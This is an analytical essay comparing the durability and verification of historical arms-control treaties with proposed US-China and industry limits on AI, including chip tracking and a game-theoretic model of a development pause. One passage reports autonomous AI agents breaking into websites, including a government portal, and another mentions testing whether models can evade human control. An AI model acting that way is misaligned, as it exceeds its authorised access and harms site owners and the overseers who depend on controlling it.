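Finland's limits lasted 43 years, while those on Germany after 1919 lasted 15. Italy and the three eastern countries rearmed because a former enemy now wanted them armed. Finland and Austria stayed neutral during the Cold War, so neither side had much to gain from lifting their limits. West Germany accepted its limits as one condition of joining a Western alliance, so its case is closer to Ikenberry's bargain than to Versailles.

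Keiger (2006) compares Germany after 1919 with Iraq after 1991 and notes that a second war followed in both cases. But the wars had different causes. Germany rearmed once the inspectors had left, while Iraq had mostly disarmed, and the United States invaded partly because it no longer had the access it needed to know this.

### Japan and the 5:5:3 ratio

Japan was one of the victors of the First World War, and it negotiated the limits it accepted at Washington in 1922. The treaty let Britain and the United States keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battle cruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. This gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3.

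Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. They believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about 1.5 times the size of the defender's. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70 per cent, below that threshold, and 1.67 times at 60 per cent, above it. The dispute was over 52,500 tons, or about one and a half battleships.

Japan had good reasons to accept the lower figure. Its navy was taking about a third of the national budget, and the United States could easily have outbuilt it. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to add to their fortifications on many Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. The United States also had two oceans to defend, and splitting its battle fleet equally between them would have left 262,500 tons in the Pacific against Japan's 315,000. The American negotiators knew how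 far they could push because their codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams.

The parties checked one another without inspectors. Each told the others when it began building a replacement ship and how large the ship would be, and the rest of their information came from spies, naval attachés and newspapers. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States had a reason to avoid inspections, because Japanese visitors might have learned how weak its defences in the Philippines were. Monitoring was weakest for fortifications on remote islands, some of which Japan closed to most foreigners.

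The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. It allowed Japan about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. The Japanese government ratified the treaty over the objections of the naval general staff. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, who died the next year. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and the navy then forced out many of the admirals who had supported the treaties.

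In 1934 Japan demanded the same overall limit as Britain and the United States, and both refused. On 29 December Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the treaty ended on 31 December 1936. Legion Magazine's *A century of disarmament* calls the treaty short-lived, though it slowed the competition in large warships for over a decade.

The ratio was the same in 1934 as in 1922, so its unfairness alone cannot explain Japan's exit. Politics in Tokyo had changed, and Japan's plans for China now made a conflict with the United States more likely. The United States had also built far fewer of the smaller warships than the treaties allowed, so Japan's real position was better than the ratio suggested. This shortfall had made the unequal terms easier for Japan to tolerate, and they became harder to tolerate after Congress authorised building up to the full limits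 in March 1934.

The arms race left Japan much worse off than the treaty had. In July 1940 Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships, more than four times Japan's old allowance for battleships. Gruber's model would have predicted that Japan would stay in the treaty, because leaving made it worse off. Japanese leaders either misjudged how an arms race would go or cared enough about equal status to accept the risk.

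### The nuclear treaty's two classes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted much longer than either of the interwar agreements, though its terms are at least as unequal. The five recognised nuclear powers promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. West Germany, Italy and Switzerland refused in the 1960s to commit themselves permanently, so the treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it.

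*A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) describes how the United States got a permanent, unconditional extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, even though many members wanted to make it depend on progress towards disarmament. An extension needed a majority of all members, not just of those who attended. Only 84 of the 140 members had come to the 1990 conference, so with a similar turnout, 71 of the 84 members present would have had to support it. American officials thought that most absent states would support them if they came, so they got the meeting moved from Geneva to New York, where more small states have diplomatic missions.

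The states that wanted disarmament got a stronger review process, a declaration of principles that included a nuclear test ban, and a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The disarmament pledges were not legally binding. The non-nuclear states also gave up their main source of leverage, the possibility that the treaty might end.

Craig and colleagues attribute the permanent extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 to the collapse of the Soviet Union. During the Cold War, a state under American pressure could turn to Moscow, but by 1995 it had no such alternative. They ask why Washington did not recommit to disarmament if its aim was to win support for a treaty that benefited everyone. Still, many non-nuclear states had their own reasons to want the treaty to be permanent, since it also stopped their neighbours from getting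 the bomb.

Since then only North Korea has left. South Africa dismantled six nuclear weapons and joined in 1991. The treaty has 191 members by the UN's count. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), an earlier paper by Coe and Vaynman, combines two explanations for this record. Most states comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. A few would build the bomb regardless, and the superpowers coerce them. The superpowers can sustain this coercion only because there are few such states.

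Suppose stopping one determined state takes 4 units of resources and is worth 3 units to each superpower. Neither would do it alone, but if they split the effort, each contributes 2 and gains 1. If each is willing to commit 10 units, they can stop five states. That is enough if five are determined to get the bomb, but not if thirty are. Cooperation also prevents one superpower from exploiting the other's efforts, for example by offering protection to an ally that the other has punished.

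Coe and Vaynman trace this cooperation to France and China, which became harder for their superpower allies to manage after they got the bomb. In *Article Review Forum 68* (introduced by Maddux, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this. He thinks the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and Washington changed course because Soviet missiles could now reach the United States. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, asks what happens if the United States no longer has the resources to enforce the rules, or if China does not want to help.

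The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and complained that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the text forward. Russia, China and Iran also blocked a smaller agreement on the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

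The five nuclear powers still cooperated over their own arsenals. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deletions included references to no first use, to a successor to New START, and to the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Of the two parts of the superpower collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe, the nuclear powers still jointly protect their own privileges but no longer jointly enforce the rules on others.

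The five nuclear-weapon states have done little to keep their promise on disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) points out that they are not negotiating with one another, that China is expanding its arsenal and that France has announced an increase in its own. The parallel with Versailles is close, because in both cases the strong presented the limits on others as a step towards their own disarmament.

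Yet the treaty has survived the disappointment for more than fifty years. Most non-nuclear states have never seriously wanted the bomb, whereas Germany wanted a large army. Members also remain legally bound when a conference fails. The treaty's weakest point is probably the few members that might want nuclear weapons, several of which rely on American protection. Bell et al. (2023) attribute the success of American non-proliferation policy to the country's material power and to a domestic consensus that made its commitments credible, but they think the policy is becoming less effective. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that rivalry among the United States, Russia and China is weakening the cooperation the treaty depends on.

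### Bans without the strongest

The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area, set the same terms for every member, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Wan and colleagues explain how a group of states negotiated the cluster munitions ban outside the usual UN forum, where any government could block a decision. These states agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories.

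Both bans had considerable effects. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. Members of the cluster munitions convention finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, then rose again with the wars in Syria, Yemen and Ukraine.

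The bans had some influence on outsiders too. The United States stayed out of the landmine treaty but has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. When it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, allies that had joined the convention banning them publicly objected. Wan and colleagues think the convention damages the reputations of states that use the weapons, but this did not stop Russia or Ukraine from using them or the United States from supplying them.

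After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its neighbours began to reconsider:

- Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first state to do so.
- Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025.
- Finland left the landmine treaty in January 2026, and Poland followed in February.
- Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the landmine treaty. The treaty does not let a withdrawal take effect while the departing state is at war, and it has no provision for suspension.

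Finland had hesitated for years before joining in 2012, and then destroyed about a million mines. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

Russia never joined the treaty, so its neighbours had given up a weapon that the state they most feared had kept. This put them in the position of the state in the missile example that complies while the other cheats, and gets 0 when it could have had 1. The disadvantage mattered little to them while they thought a Russian attack unlikely, and it still matters little to most members far from Russia. The five that left were not cheating and gave the required notice, so better inspections would not have kept them in. A treaty that binds only the states that choose to join can last for decades, but members next to a strong state that refused to join are the most likely to leave.

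### Does equality make verification stronger?

Unequal agreements might also be harder to verify. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), also from the Uppsala research sprint, scores the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The score depends most on the number of ways of checking and how much access inspectors get. It also includes whether inspectors are independent, whether inspections start automatically, the provisions on national technical means, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover.

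| Agreement | Score | Parties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 | 2, later 5 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.8 | 2 | Expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 | 2, later more | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 | 8 participants | Collapsed after the US left in 2018 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 | More than 30 | In force without the US and Russia |
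| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | 189 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 | More than 50 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 | More than 90 | In force |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, with many exceptions. Miars and colleagues conclude that political symmetry, more than danger, explains the highest scores. Washington and Moscow had the same reason to demand strict checks and the same ability to insist on them. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The evolution of arms control* (2013) makes the related point that the architects of Cold War arms control could assume a rough balance of military strength, doctrine and fears between the two sides.

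The Iran deal is strong evidence against this reading. Only Iran admitted extra inspectors, and the governments on the other side were far stronger, yet the deal scored almost as high as the INF Treaty. The Versailles commissions also had very deep access, which Germany had no choice but to accept. Strong verification can therefore come from one side's power to demand it as well as from a balance of power. Balance alone isn't enough to produce it. Washington and Moscow were roughly equal when they signed the 1972 limits on missiles and the 2002 Moscow Treaty, and neither agreement added inspections.

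Another explanation is that two parties are easier to organise than many. They can design checks around each other's particular weapons, and no third state can weaken the text. The score may also favour two-party agreements because it counts provisions on national technical means, and the other Uppsala study found that every clause protecting them was in a bilateral treaty, though the score's credit for independent inspectors favours larger agreements. Large numbers do not rule out strong verification. Open Skies has more than thirty parties and scores above the average for high-risk weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every state has joined, has its own inspectors.

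Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security fits more of these cases. It can explain, for example, why Washington and Moscow changed their minds about inspecting intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, although the balance of power between them had not changed much. It does not cover Versailles, where Germany could not refuse inspection.

The scores are also a poor guide to how long an agreement will last. The four highest-scoring agreements have all ended, although START I ran its full term, while the three lowest-scoring are still in force. Rivals ask for strict checks when the weapons matter and the temptation to cheat is high, and those same conditions make an agreement harder to sustain. Few states have wanted to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, so the treaty that forbids it has never faced much pressure.

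### Inequality or neglect

Germany's case is the closest to a test, because the terms of Versailles stayed almost the same while enforcement changed. Between 1920 and 1926, with inspectors in the country and troops on the Rhine, Germany cheated on a small scale. After both had left, it rearmed openly within five years. This suggests that the withdrawal of force determined when the limits collapsed, though Hitler also came to power in those years. The Iran deal ended in a similar way, except that the United States, the dominant party, abandoned the agreement while Iran was still complying.

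Japan does not fit this pattern. Britain and the United States still wanted the naval limits in 1934, and the American fleet was about to grow. But neither had promised to force Japan to stay, and the treaty allowed it to withdraw lawfully. The landmine treaty shows that members can leave an agreement when a stronger outsider becomes more threatening, even if the terms are equal and no dominant party has withdrawn.

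Inequality seems to matter most when the weaker party badly wants what the agreement forbids. The strong party then has to keep enforcing the agreement, which could fail if its leaders tire of the effort, feel guilty or change priorities. South Korea may become a test of this. Polls have found for years that most South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons, but its governments have stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the United States has promised to defend the country.

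## What this means for agreements on AI

As of December 2026, no treaty limits how powerful an AI system a country or company may build. The United States and China have agreed to talk, some AI companies have signed a voluntary accord, and three American states have passed laws covering the largest developers. Of these, only the state laws are legally binding, and they mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents.

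### What exists in December 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and afterwards each government published a list of results. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, has nearly the same wording but calls the technology "super intelligence" and says the two leaders agreed to use that term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and does not mention "super intelligence".

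Neither text defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would answer the line on each side. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who was thinking of the autonomous OpenAI agents that had broken into websites, including an Australian government portal. If American agents did this to Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. The channel might help with that. Britain and Germany had no such channel when stray German bombers hit London in August 1940. But like the 1963 hotline, the new channel does not limit what either side may build.

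The Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first round of talks in September, and the two governments scheduled the next for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Bessent expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, considers this exchange one of the most valuable possible results of the talks, especially for tests of whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control.

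The November understanding is vaguer. On 20 November, after Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military decisions. The agreement appears in no written statement from the meeting, according to VOA. Bessent gave two versions of it, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow smaller operations to be launched without human involvement.

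China's account is more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". In *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Czech site Centrum.cz points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems, and asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, that humans must decide on any use of nuclear weapons.

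Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be hard even if both wanted it, because a satellite can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer thought about a computer's recommendation before approving it. An analyst quoted by VOA thinks the Chinese army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies, so keeping the promise could slow an army down in a war. The understanding is most likely to hold where generals don't want to hand the decision to AI anyway.

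AI companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September. It is supposed to be "morally binding", which in legal terms makes it a political commitment. Concern for their reputation can keep companies to such a promise only if others would discover a breach, and the accord has no outside check to reveal one.

The state laws impose requirements that the accord lacks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than a day's revenue for the smallest company covered. Illinois's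 SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

| Arrangement | Legally binding? | Verified? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | No, and there is little in it to verify |
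| US–China understanding on military decisions | No, and unwritten | No |
| White House Accord | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Mostly through companies' own reports and whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | Mostly through companies' own reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2027 | Independent audits from 2028 |

The state laws are not agreements between rivals, and they cannot restrain a Chinese government programme. The Illinois audits could still matter internationally by getting companies used to keeping records for outsiders. IAEA inspectors check accounts that states and plant operators already keep, and an AI inspectorate would need similar records.

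### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for verifying AI limits start with chips, because developers need many of them and they are physical objects that inspectors can count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and divides the task into three problems. Inspectors have to follow new chips from the factory to monitored data centres, make sure that those data centres keep the rules, and find any chips that a party has hidden.

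New chips are the easiest to track, because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking is feasible today, and that in the worst case the parties could halt production at a handful of sites. They also think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now. But as China's chip industry grows, a register of chips would increasingly depend on access to Chinese factories as well.

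Large data centres are also fairly easy to watch from outside because, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes, they and their power sources are visible. The article adds that an agreement could require their owners to produce logs of how they used the computers. Inspectors would then need to know whether the logs were true. Koopmanschap and Barten list the verification methods in existing proposals, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and devices on the chips themselves.

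The developer could record the calculation for a declared training run, and inspectors could repeat parts of it to see whether they get the same result. As with New START's warhead checks, a random sample would expose a large violation much more reliably than a small one. By repeating 20 segments, inspectors would have an 88 per cent chance of finding a false one if a tenth of the record was false, but only an 18 per cent chance if a hundredth was. If doubts remain, Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching the machines off, because it is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a data centre has no power than to confirm what it is computing.

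Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these methods together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that others can check, and distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The eight proposals include candidates for each, such as inspectors for oversight, cryptographic records of training for proof, and controls built into chips for infrastructure. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and still need testing. Some could also expose commercial and military secrets, which is what worries Daley.

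Finding hidden chips is the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI, which used public sources and satellite images to identify facilities housing about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch was looking only for large sites, and it could name the owners of 15.7 million chips, so governments with intelligence services should be able to locate more. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller data centres are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check.

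Whether this matters depends on how much computing a dangerous system needs. If a violation takes a very large data centre, present methods might be good enough to detect it. As developers learn to do more with fewer chips, violations become possible at smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail before the other two kinds of control do. That point may be closer than outsiders think. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of its training compute were typically too high.

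The eight proposals give more attention to monitored data centres than to finding hidden ones. The nuclear record suggests that these priorities should be reversed, since Iraq, Iran and Syria all hid work away from the material they had declared. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if new chips are tracked reliably, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Iraq's declarations after 1991 show how long that first search can take. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not whether any government would allow such a search.

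### A pause that gets harder to police

Even if inspectors could find a violation, the other side would need enough time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how that time changes during a pause in AI development. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the model to Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

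The model has a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Most of the follower's progress, 81 per cent at the start, comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, those ideas run out as the follower gets closer, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. When both pause, the gap stays the same, but both countries go on installing chips, and their total computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up sooner. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

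Each country can pause or secretly advance. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each country faces the same temptations as in the missile example, with different numbers. Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that strategic control, meaning a dominant position once the technology matures, is worth another 4, which the two split equally if both pause AI development or both advance it. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, but a country that advances while the other pauses gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

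If the rival detects the breakout in time, it resumes development, and the cheater gets the race payoff of 1.0. With a chance p of timely detection, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so the deterrence condition is

3.2 − 2.2p ≤ 2.5, which means p ≥ 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

The missile example needed a 50 per cent chance of detection to deter cheating. Here a successful cheater gains 0.7 and a cheater who is caught loses 1.5, so a 32 per cent chance is enough. That threshold depends only on the payoffs, but the detection rate inspectors need to reach it also depends on the length of the response window. With 12 months to find a breakout, they need a rate of about 0.032 findings a month, so they would take 31 months on average to find one. A breakout that went ahead anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, so a government that wanted safety rather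 than deterrence would need much closer monitoring.

Each country must also gain at least as much from an agreement as it loses to monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 points for every unit of the monthly rate, so 0.032 findings a month lowers it by 0.86. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 points more than a race, so neither country will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that. This participation condition caps monitoring at 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate inspectors need 6.9 months to reach a 32 per cent chance of a finding, so no agreement in this example can work with a shorter window.

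| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | What cooperation is worth after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but paying them would leave both countries worse off than a race, which is worth 1.0. Plan A's pause lasts five years, more than three times as long as those 18.9 months.

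If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.4 months is enough, and cooperation stays worthwhile through month 31.8. The example stops applying then because the pause is due to end at month 36. The time left is no longer than the follower would need to catch up, so development would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of almost 14 months, and the agreement can never start.

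Political delay also makes the last workable date earlier. If the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, that date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, to month 10.9. A government that argued for two years over ambiguous evidence, as the United States did over Russia's cruise missile, would have no time left.

In the model, a pause lasts longer if the agreement also commits both countries to the same safety research and inspectors verify that too. Cooperation then becomes safer and therefore worth more, which moves the date to month 25.5. The window shrinks because the number of chips keeps growing, so slowing that growth would address the cause. Gan does not model a treaty limit on chip production, but two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one.

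### When the rivals are closer or further apart

In Gan's model a wider gap in computing power or capability makes an agreement last longer, because the follower needs more time to catch up. A follower that is still six months behind but does more of its own research, so that the leader's ideas supply 41 per cent of its initial progress instead of 81, would need 7.6 months to catch up at the start of the pause. The agreement would then last only until month 2.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin.

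Miars and colleagues found the strictest verification in agreements between near-equal rivals such as Washington and Moscow, who kept to New START's limits for years. That experience seems to conflict with Gan's result for equals, but the result depends on how large a lead has to be to decide the contest, and neither side could have won a nuclear war with a few hundred extra warheads. If six months of progress is enough, two equal countries can never start an agreement. If it takes 12 months, they can keep one until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8, longer than in the main example. Nobody knows which of these leads is closest to the truth for AI.

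Unequal stakes work differently. In Gan's main example, each country gets half of the strategic control if they race. If the leader would get 55 per cent instead, the follower's payoff from mutual restraint falls to 2.32 and its payoff from a race to 0.88, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2. The chance of detection needed to deter a breakout rises to 0.88/2.32, or 38 per cent, and the follower will also pay less for monitoring. The agreement then lasts until month 10.8. It lasts only until month 2.9 if the leader would get 60 per cent, but until month 25.7 if the leader would get 45 per cent.

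The follower has less time to be caught cheating, so it must have more to lose. This resembles Ikenberry's advice that a dominant state offer better terms than it has to. A wider lead could also give the leader a larger share of the stakes, and the two effects would then oppose each other. Gan does not say which would be stronger.

American chip controls already aim to slow the follower. In the model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving the rate at which ideas reach it from the leader adds 2.9 months. Protecting research secrets might therefore delay the follower more than restricting chips, though Gan does not estimate what either would cost.

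### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls the payoffs and the monitoring cost illustrative, and the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The dates result from those choices and are not forecasts for a treaty. The direction of the main result is more robust. The time to respond gets shorter as long as chips accumulate while capability stands still.

The model also leaves out the harm that inspection can do to a country's security, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. Suppose that what inspectors learn lowers each country's payoff by another 0.5 points, whatever happens later. The most that either would give up for monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1.0 points, and the shortest workable window rises from 6.9 to 10.3 months. The agreement would then last just under six months. Gan's model also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms,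 although the missile example showed that false alarms make cheating harder to deter.

The agreement also assumes that the leader will resume the race if it detects a breakout. It will if racing has a higher payoff than waiting, such as 1.0 against 0.6. Gan also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and a full three-year pause only 2.3 per cent. At those odds the leader would rather wait than race, so its threat to race isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

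The more dangerous governments think a race would be, the more they gain from a pause and the less they can enforce it by threatening to race. They would need a punishment that does not also endanger them, such as sanctions or cutting off the violator's chips. The model does not include such a punishment, but the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions show how useful one can be.

The breakout might also matter less than the model assumes. A follower that secretly passed the paused leader would lose its source of borrowed ideas. In Gan's simulation, the leader would still reach the most advanced stage first, at month 39.6, once it restarted on schedule. The follower gains from cheating only if a temporary lead is itself valuable, for example because it can use the lead against its rival immediately. Even when all the conditions hold, a race remains possible, because each country still does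 best to race if it expects the other to.

### Who would set the terms

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that Washington and Beijing lead a group of countries in limiting how large AI training runs may be and restricting some kinds of research. People could go on using today's safe applications. The case for starting with these two countries is that they lead the field and that an agreement between two is easier to police than one among many. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September summit that efforts to keep AI under control are short of time rather than chips, energy or money, and that the two governments could gain more time by reaching an agreement.

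The two presidents have sent mixed signals. Before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November he said both leaders wanted regulation, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports, but he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but he also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made Trump more willing to talk. In Gan's model such a lead makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also gives the leading side a reason to think it doesn't need one.

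Other countries would probably have to accept what Washington and Beijing agreed, much as they accepted the nuclear order that the superpowers built in the 1960s. That could work while few of them can build frontier systems. If the computing power required fell, more states could build them, and Washington and Beijing would have to persuade or coerce those states too. Coe and Vaynman's explanation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on there being few such states.

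A coalition of other states could also write its own rules, as the supporters of the cluster munitions ban did. It would have more leverage than they had, because the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan are home to companies that every frontier developer needs, and together these three could make it much harder for anyone to expand. But the United States can itself restrict exports by the Dutch company ASML, and South Korea and Taiwan rely on American help against their neighbours, so they are unlikely to use that leverage against Washington's wishes. A treaty without the two leading powers could still bind its members and embarrass outsiders, but most of the systems that worried its members would be built elsewhere.

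The leading companies have also proposed limits. On 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

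Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, the geometric mean is one quarter and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would score 1. Perplexity is easy to calculate, and two companies that tested their models on the same unseen text could compare results without revealing how they built them, which would avoid some of the secrecy problem that inspections raise.

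Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on this measure on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks and can make it more capable without improving its predictions. The naval powers had a similar problem after 1922, when they competed in cruisers until the London treaty limited those too.

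A limit that only some developers accept may also raise the overall risk by letting the others catch up. Gan simulates a rule that caps the leader's monthly risk while the follower races on. The rule lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent when the follower is ignored, but raises the chance that either country causes one from 80 to 97 per cent. The cap slows the leader late in development, when its systems are most dangerous, and the follower catches up at that stage. Holding research to 5 per cent of the leader's computing power throughout, with a quarter going to safety, lowers the combined risk to 41 per cent. These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes. If the follower carries on afterwards, the 5 per cent limit still leaves a risk of 86 per cent.

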